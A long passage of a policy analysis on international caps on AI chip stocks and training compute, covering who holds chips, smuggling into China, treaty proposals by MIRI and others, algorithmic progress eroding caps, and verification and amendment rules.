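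The two-party treaty would be the easiest to negotiate because the United States and Russia have done it before. Devyatkin wants a successor to New START to keep its limits and also cover new weapons such as Russia's Poseidon and the American hypersonic missile Dark Eagle. It would have public support in the United States. Devyatkin cites a January 2026 poll in which 91 per cent of Americans favoured negotiating a new agreement with Russia, and 85 per cent of Trump's voters thought he should accept Putin's offer.

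A review clause would address the American complaint that such a treaty does not account for China. It could, for example, require talks if China passed 1,000 warheads, and allow agreed increases if the talks failed to find another response. At SIPRI's estimated growth rate for 2025, about 20 warheads a year, China would not reach 1,000 until about 2045. At 50 a year, it would get there in 2033. In a ten-year treaty, the clause might therefore never be needed, or might be needed before the treaty was two-thirds over.

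The parties would have to agree on how to tell whether China had passed the threshold. China does not publish the size of its arsenal. The United States faced the same problem in 1938, when it suspected Japan was building oversized battleships but could not prove it. A threshold based on silos or submarines would be easier to verify than one based on warheads, but it would be a poorer measure of China's strength.

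Russia would probably ask for its own triggers, covering British and French warheads and American interceptors in space. If the treaty included them all, any of several countries could set off an increase without breaking a promise. A procedure like the one from 1936 might offer some protection, because it required governments to justify the size of each increase and gave them three months to negotiate a smaller one. It would work only if Washington wanted some extra weapons to deal with China but did not insist on a lead over Russia, and if Moscow was willing to match only part of the increase.

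## Would AI chips held outside an agreement undo a cap on chip stocks?

Chips held outside an agreement could quickly defeat a cap meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system, because building one might take only a fraction of one per cent of the world's chips. They would take years to defeat a cap meant to preserve a balance of power, because only China has a stock that could approach the American one. In both cases the parties could stop selling outsiders the means to build up their stocks, an option they never had with missiles.

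### Who holds the chips?

The United States has most of the world's AI chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. The American share is still rising, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on a Taiwanese news site (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

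Converting these shares into H100-equivalents requires a world total, which is only roughly known. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 of the largest sites had the capacity of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, though some of those sites were still under construction. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If that stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, it would also have reached 44 million by the end of July 2026. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, a more recent estimate for new capacity in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it would have reached 38 million. The table assumes 40 million.

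| Holder | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | About 29 million |
| China | About 10% | About 4 million |
| All other countries | About 18% | About 7 million |
| – European Union | Under 5% | Under 2 million |
| – Saudi Arabia and the UAE | About 0.2% (one licensed sale) | Up to 88,000 |

The European share comes from a chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which gives China a higher share of 15 per cent. The Gulf figure is the size of one sale, not a count of installed chips. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Epoch AI's conversions imply that a chip of that generation equals about 2.5 H100s. The National's *UAE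 receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) dates the first arrivals in the UAE to May 2026.

China's stock is the most uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that data on Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems, so they are lower bounds. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US compute at about seven times China's, which fits the table. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times China's, which would mean a Chinese stock of little more than 3 million.

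The effect of a cap depends on the unit it counts, as it did with missiles. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. A cap on the number of chips would therefore restrict China much more than a cap on compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

The parties would also have to decide which country a chip belongs to. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have data centres abroad. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, which American export rules generally allow. Counting chips by location would leave those rented chips out of China's total, while counting them by ownership would assign chips used by American companies' foreign customers to the United States.

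### China's own chips and the smuggled ones

Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, recently overtook Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress. That think tank estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would make roughly 155,000 to 400,000. Its latest chip also still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

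Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half were in a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, and gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend heavily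 on guesses about sales that nobody observed.

Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair for the world's stock, of which smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent at the end of 2025, but badly misleading for China's, of which they made up a much larger share.

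China's stock could also jump if Beijing changed its import policy. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same computing capacity, so these chips alone would increase China's stock by about 15 per cent.

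### How many chips does an outsider need to matter?

When a cap is meant to preserve a balance of power, an outsider matters once its stock begins to rival those of the parties. If the United States and its allies froze their stocks while China stayed outside the agreement, China would start with 4 million H100-equivalents, about 14 per cent of America's 29 million. China's warheads equalled a similar share of New START's limit when the United States signed the treaty in 2010, and had grown to 40 per cent of it when Washington let the limits lapse in 2026.

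To have 40 per cent of the American chip stock, China would need another 7.6 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that Huawei made 400,000 in the first year, the top of the estimated range, and doubled its output every year. China's stock would then grow as follows:

| Years after the freeze | China's stock (millions) | Share of the American stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 18% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 34% |
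| 5 | 16.4 | 57% |
| 6 | 29.2 | 101% |

Doubling every year is probably too fast. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year and the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's fell from 4 per cent to 1 per cent in two years, Huawei's output would grow by only about 25 per cent a year. At that rate, China would need about eight years to reach 40 per cent of the American stock and nearly thirteen to match it. Smuggling at the estimated 2025 rate of about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year would cut the time to reach 40 per cent to about six years.

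The United States might become uneasy well before China caught up. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot use all the extra chips equally well. Even so, the parties would have several years' warning. They could also safely ignore small holders such as the two Gulf companies, whose licensed chips equal about 0.3 per cent of the American stock.

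If a cap is meant to prevent a dangerous system, an outsider matters once it has enough chips to build that system, however small its share. The number it needs is:

chips = C ÷ (r × t)

Here C is the compute the system requires, r is the number of operations each chip performs per second, and t is the time available in seconds. Nobody knows what C is, but suppose it is 10²⁷ operations. That is ten times the level that had become a common trigger for extra government scrutiny by 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and a developer might achieve half of that in practice. To finish in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, the outsider would need about 63,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the world's stock.

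If someone put all the chips licensed to the two Gulf companies in one cluster, they could finish the job in about 130 days. If the parties doubled their own stocks, the outsider's share would halve but the danger would be the same. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion of the total.

National totals can exaggerate this danger, because the chips have to work together. China has only three of the 60 or so largest data centres in Liang's report. Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggled chips may be even more scattered. One Chinese dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A government determined to build one large system could gather them, but that would take time and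 might attract attention.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the fullest proposal for limiting AI hardware. It aims to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (AI much better than people at all intellectual tasks) until developers know how to make it safe, rather than to preserve a balance between countries. Under the proposal, countries could keep their existing chips and go on using existing AI models.

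The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which they could later expand. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller runs. It would also restrict some AI research, so that better methods did not make up for the limits on compute.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They reject a voluntary register because some owners would refuse to take part and each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them.

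Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant features for the chips, which might reduce the need for inspections.

The limit of 16 H100s is very low. At the speed assumed above, that many would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could do little. But a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has the capacity of about 20 H100s, so the coalition would have to track individual servers.

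The coalition would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. To encourage those countries to join, members would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they could impose sanctions on countries that refused. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger steps to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms control and nonproliferation agreements. They say the agreement could fail because of countries outside it or secret projects inside it, and that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work.

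### How much time would a partial halt buy?

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are based on the state of AI in mid-2025 and cover only the time needed to reach the level at which the leaders stopped, not the time needed to get from there to superintelligence.

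Later estimates are close to the six-month figure. Parrack described the American lead as a few months in October 2026, and Wang put it at six to nine months in November. But a pause would change the conditions behind these estimates. Chinese developers can learn from American models by training on their answers, and a pause would leave them without new ones. They would also have to advance past the best existing American models with about a seventh of the American compute. However, Parrack warns that China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing a finished model or the methods behind it.

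The estimate of a couple of years is harder to update, because no third country is close to the frontier. A shortage of chips would not necessarily cause the delay, since countries other than the United States and China have about 7 million H100-equivalents, or about a third of the world's total at the end of 2025. But those chips are spread across dozens of countries, and American companies own some of them, so the US government could order those companies to comply with a halt abroad. A third country would also need skilled researchers. The estimate is plausible if the country has to train them and develop its own methods, but much too long if it can steal a recent model and already has a large cluster.

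### Why chips are easier to deny than missiles

The parties to the INF Treaty could not have cut off China's supply of missiles, because China made its own. Most countries, however, cannot make advanced AI chips and have to buy them from a supply chain that a few states control. Nearly all such chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the stage that produces the finished component. Belfield notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods that countries control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

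The Gulf purchases show that the United States can influence other countries' chip stocks. HUMAIN and G42 had the money for thousands of advanced chips but still needed American permission to buy them. The United States already attaches conditions to some sales to China. Under a recent rule described by the Institute for Progress, a company seeking a licence to sell certain chips there must certify that the sale will not reduce the supply to American customers. That rule protects American buyers, but a government could attach safety conditions to licences in the same way.

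Belfield proposes doing this through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified that country's rules for developing the most powerful systems. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a registry. Later stages would add random audits, security features on the chips and records of each change of owner.

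The agreement would reward countries for regulating AI without capping any country's chip stock, whereas Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of more capable systems. But unlike the 2007 appeal to join the INF ban, the agreement offers outsiders something valuable in return for joining, because they would get chips.

The offer is weakest for China, which is developing its own chips. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs as a joint project and leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. Beijing might reasonably think that a certificate from such a system would only allow it to remain in second place.

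### Would denial work?

A common objection is that denying chips to a country encourages it to make its own. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* makes this case in its title. Huawei's rise within China supports it, and so does Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s in Hong Kong, if the aim is to protect demand for Chinese chips. But Huawei still doesn't rival Nvidia in total output, despite its bigger share of the Chinese market. Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory also limit its production, so the objection is stronger against an agreement that denied only finished chips.

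Few other countries could follow China's example. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world's existing chips and factories were gone. But their proposal would leave those chips and factories in place, so a country that broke the agreement could move much faster. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

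Export controls cannot solve the problem of chips already outside an agreement. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up only about 16 per cent of it in two years. That would be reassuring if the aim were to preserve a balance, but the old chips would matter just as much as before for preventing a dangerous system. A limit on new production would also stop their share from shrinking.

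Smuggling would weaken denial, but smuggled chips are expensive. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that the servers are on sale there for up to $3.4 million each, five or six times the American price. At that price, the 63,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example would cost about $10.7 billion, against roughly $2 billion in the United States. Most governments could not justify the expense, but a rich and determined one could. It would also need to buy more than 3,000 servers without anyone stopping the sales.

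Fewer chips would probably leak out under an agreement between the United States and China than are smuggled today. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers there have little to fear from their own government. If Beijing joined, it would have a reason to shut the dealers down and to stop chips from reaching other countries. American officials are also considering ways to verify chips' locations (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Scher and colleagues doubt that such methods would help much with chips whose location inspectors do not already know, since an owner could refuse to install the software. Outsiders could also rent computing capacity in a member country without importing chips, so the coalition would have to control cloud services as well as shipments.

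Some American proposals would leave China outside. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies should build up AI infrastructure together and pull ahead. Anthropic, the AI company, wants tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to compute so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. Neither proposes a cap, but if a coalition of democracies later agreed to one, China would be the largest outsider, with about 4 million H100-equivalents and its own chip industry.

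Such a coalition could probably keep its lead for years under a fairly generous ceiling. But it could not stop China from building a system that needs 63,000 H100-equivalents, because even the low estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 is more than twice that number.

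## Which developments outside a chip cap could undermine it?

The biggest threat to a chip cap is progress in training methods, which lets a developer build the same AI system with fewer chips. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens, but at the rates most of them estimate, a cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to a few hundred or fewer within five years to keep the same systems out of reach. Attacks on the other side's chips could also destabilise a cap, but there is much less evidence for that.

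### Substitutes and counters

A linked capability can be a substitute or a counter. A substitute gives a state the same result with fewer of the capped items, as MIRVs did under SALT I. A counter cancels the value of the other side's items, as missile defence does.

A substitute makes a cap too high to do its job, so the parties have to keep lowering it. Counters create the opposite pressure, because a state threatened by one sees the cap as too low and wants extra items to replace those it expects to lose.

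| Development | Kind | What it would undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Substitute | Any limit on chips or training compute |
| Copying from stronger models | Substitute | Any such limit, up to the level of the model copied |
| Faster chips | Substitute | A limit on the number of chips, but not one in H100-equivalents |
| More compute spent running models | Substitute | A per-run training cap, more than a chip stock cap |
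| Training spread over many sites | Substitute | A limit on the size of each cluster, but not on the total stock |
| AI-assisted cyber attack or defence | Counter | A party's confidence that its permitted chips are enough |
| Sabotage of data centres | Counter | The same |
| AI that threatens second-strike forces | Counter to nuclear weapons, not to chips | Nuclear ceilings directly, and a chip cap indirectly |

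The parties could deal with several of the substitutes by choosing carefully what to count. Algorithmic progress and copying are harder to deal with because they get round every kind of hardware limit.

### How fast would a cap have to shrink?

Suppose that a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s to train in a given time, and that the parties set their cap just below that number. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after t years the cap must be no more than:

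100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

Training the system would take about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 410 after five. After eight years, 16 chips would be enough, and that is the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (range 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 6.3).

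Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of sixfold a year, with results for different model families ranging from 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different levels were averaged, and the post's forecast for the next year is 20-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his best guess to tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

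At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for only a 2.1-fold fall each year between 2012 and 2023. The table applies each rate to the same 100,000-chip cap.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after five years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | About 2,450 | 11.8 |
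| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | About 410 | 8.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | About 13 | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 | 3.8 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | Less than 1 | 2.9 |

The last rows show how sensitive the result is to the rate, but they are not good forecasts. The high estimates come from few models, so one unusual pair can distort them. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year. A tenfold yearly rate implies that methods improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe and thinks much of the gain came from better training data. The source of the gain makes little difference to a cap, however, because better data also reduces the number of chips a developer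 needs.

All these calculations assume that the cap is meant to keep a dangerous system out of reach. If it is meant to preserve a balance of power, shared progress does no harm, and the danger is that one side gets ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach the same capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers' methods. Two countries with equal chip stocks could therefore differ greatly in what they could build, and inspectors counting chips would not see the difference.

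### Why the 13-fold fall in price is a different measure

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, reaching 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

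This is the price of running a finished model, so it does not belong in the formula for a training cap. It also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between companies. A developer can even lower it by spending more on training to produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of better methods by looking only at open models and subtracting the fall in hardware prices. This reduced the yearly fall from between fivefold and tenfold to about threefold. The threefold figure is still useful for a cap as a rough guide to how quickly the number of chips needed to run a dangerous model might fall.

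### Would a cap slow the research too?

A cap might not have to shrink so fast if it also slowed the discovery of better methods, and Gundlach and colleagues think it could. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. Most of the other improvements they tested gave about the same small benefit at every scale.

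If most progress works like this, much of the measured gain came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. A limit on training runs would then slow both these gains and the discovery of new ideas whose value shows only in large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to Scher and colleagues' proposal and concludes that a firm cap on training runs would work better than they assumed and that there would be less need to restrict research.

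The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a current leading model's size, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in the training that follows the initial run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes most of the open progress since 2019 to better data. Epoch AI noted that capabilities had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

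Barnett, a MIRI researcher and one of Scher's co-authors, tested the question more directly in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025) by asking which past discoveries a cap would have prevented. The study listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. All were used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors.

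For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. The study separately estimated hardware capacity, because some innovations need many chips but few operations. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. They were mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to check them.

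Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The researchers who introduced the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight much older chips, which had about 1 per cent of the capacity of eight H100s. So even a cap of eight H100s would not have stopped the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most important innovation of the period.

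The study has several weaknesses, and they do not all point the same way:

- It counts only published experiments. Failed attempts and later tests at larger scale may have used far more compute, so the cap might have blocked more than half.
- It covers only pre-training in open models. The leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, and later stages of training may have different requirements.
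- Some papers did not report their hardware, and developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model.
- Researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap they could run smaller experiments, stop them sooner or look for ideas that need fewer chips.
- It treats all innovations as equally valuable, although a few probably account for most of the progress.

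The compute used to develop new innovations was also more than doubling each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. That is well within a cap of 100,000 chips, but more than a cap that had shrunk to 410 would allow. Algorithmic progress might therefore slow in the later years of a shrinking cap, though by then a dangerous system would need few chips.

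### Faster chips, copying and scattered training

A cap on the number of chips would let owners replace old chips with better ones. Swapping 100,000 H100s for the same number of Nvidia's B300s would raise an owner's capacity to about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The parties could prevent this by counting in H100-equivalents, but they could not stop computing from getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that would make training the same system about 900 times cheaper after five years. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre harder to detect.

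Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first models trained to reason at length gained as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. A cap on the compute used in each training run would not limit this extra computing, but a cap on chip stocks would, because running a model takes chips too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that dangerous amounts of it might be possible only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

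A developer can save even more compute by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation mostly passes on existing abilities, so a halt to the training of stronger models would limit what it could achieve. Stealing a finished model requires no training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones, and could never be sure that its owner had deleted every copy.

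Distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, would get round limits on the size of a cluster. Training a system that needs 63,000 H100s would take nearly 4,000 clusters of 16, which would be very hard to assemble and coordinate in secret. After five years of threefold progress a year, the same training would take only 16 such clusters, assuming the chips worked as well apart as together. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but expects a skilled adversary might evade the providers.

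A cap on training runs would also let the stock of chips keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which compute doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After two years it needs less than six, so the leader has much less time to detect the cheating and respond. Under Gan's assumptions about the cost of monitoring, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for just under 19 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact figure means little, but the mechanism is plausible and is an argument for capping the stock of chips as well as training.

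### What could cancel the value of the other side's chips?

AI-assisted cyber defence is the closest equivalent to missile defence. If one country used AI to secure its networks, its rival's chips would be less useful for attacking them, and the rival might want more chips. A country could also use cyber attacks to disable a rival's data centres or steal its models. Scher and colleagues argue that governments may eventually be able to protect all critical systems, but that AI will probably be able to attack those systems before then. They argue for halting AI in general, and do not estimate how cyber defence or cyber attacks would affect a chip cap.

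The threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to hold spare chips, much as missile defence gives it a reason to hold spare warheads. A state that expected to lose a third of its chips would need 50% more to end up with the same number. It could also scatter them over more sites, which would make them harder to inspect. Concentrating chips in a few monitored data centres would make them easier to count but also easier to attack. Unlike warheads, though, chips are useful every day and not just after an attack, so a government might accept some risk of losing them.

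Supporters of a chip agreement see sabotage mainly as a way to enforce it. MIRI would allow cyber operations and the seizure or disabling of hardware if sanctions failed, and it cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. That precedent is evidence that governments will attack a programme they fear, but weaker evidence that such attacks work for long, since they had to be repeated.

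AI might also help a state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, so that fewer would survive a first strike. This would undermine nuclear deterrence directly, but a chip cap only indirectly. A country that feared for its second-strike force could add warheads or refuse any cap that left its rival with many more chips. It might also welcome a cap that held the rival back. Scher and colleagues mention this threat to deterrence as one of several risks, but do not say how likely it is or how many chips it would take. If a specialised system running on few chips were enough, a chip cap would do little to prevent it.

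### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as hardware to address algorithmic progress. They argue that if methods keep improving threefold a year, ordinary computers will eventually be dangerous, and inspectors cannot watch them all. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to almost two years of normal progress.

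The draft treaty would restrict research on how to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, how to train it outside monitored facilities, and how to build better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned work, but research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

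To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to track, and a secret project that recruited many of them would be hard to hide.

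Restricting research would have serious drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it controversial and "normally a bad idea". It would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and governments could abuse the power to monitor scientists. The American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works.

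The most serious objection is that research is much harder to verify than chips, which come from only a few companies. A few people with ordinary computers can start developing a new training method, as Scher and colleagues concede. Researchers can also move to countries outside the agreement, and a government that refuses inspections of its military data centres is unlikely to allow them for its classified research. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But Barnett found that half of the innovations in the study needed no more than eight H100s, which makes MIRI's estimate less reassuring.

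Even an imperfect ban could be useful. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 100,000-chip cap would have to fall to about 13,000 in five years instead of 410. Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If Forethought's argument is right, such limits would probably work best alongside a cap on training runs, because new methods become easier to find as runs grow and their advantages become more obvious.

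Tracking researchers would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to make much difference. There are now signs that AI is speeding up the work of its developers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. If AI takes over more of the research, inspectors will have to check what existing models are doing on permitted chips, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

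## Could a chip cap be written to withstand these pressures?

A carefully drafted chip cap could adjust as chips and training methods improve, and could let members respond to outsiders without leaving. But drafting could not make the country with the most chips want a cap. No chip cap is currently under negotiation.

### How two drafts handle change

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training runs and requires chips to be monitored, but it does not cap a country's total stock of chips. Its rules for amendment and withdrawal could work equally well for a stock cap. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has nearly the same limits but spreads power among more states.

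| Rule | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | US and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Urgent change to a threshold | Lasts 30 days, then needs council consensus | Lasts 30 days, then needs a council majority |
| Surprise inspection | Council consensus | Council majority |
| Amendment | Council consensus | All parties accept it, or the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days |
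| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

Under the consensus rule, either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Each could still monitor the other through its own intelligence services, and inspectors would already be working in the declared data centres. Majority voting would remove the veto, but it would also let other countries tighten the limits on the United States and China against their wishes, which neither is likely to accept.

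### Scheduled reviews

Reviews are meant to keep a cap up to date, but AI can change a lot in the three years between them. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given system falls 27-fold in that time, so a cap set at the right level would be 27 times too high by the first review. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter. They also let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The body's staff would test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds were still low enough.

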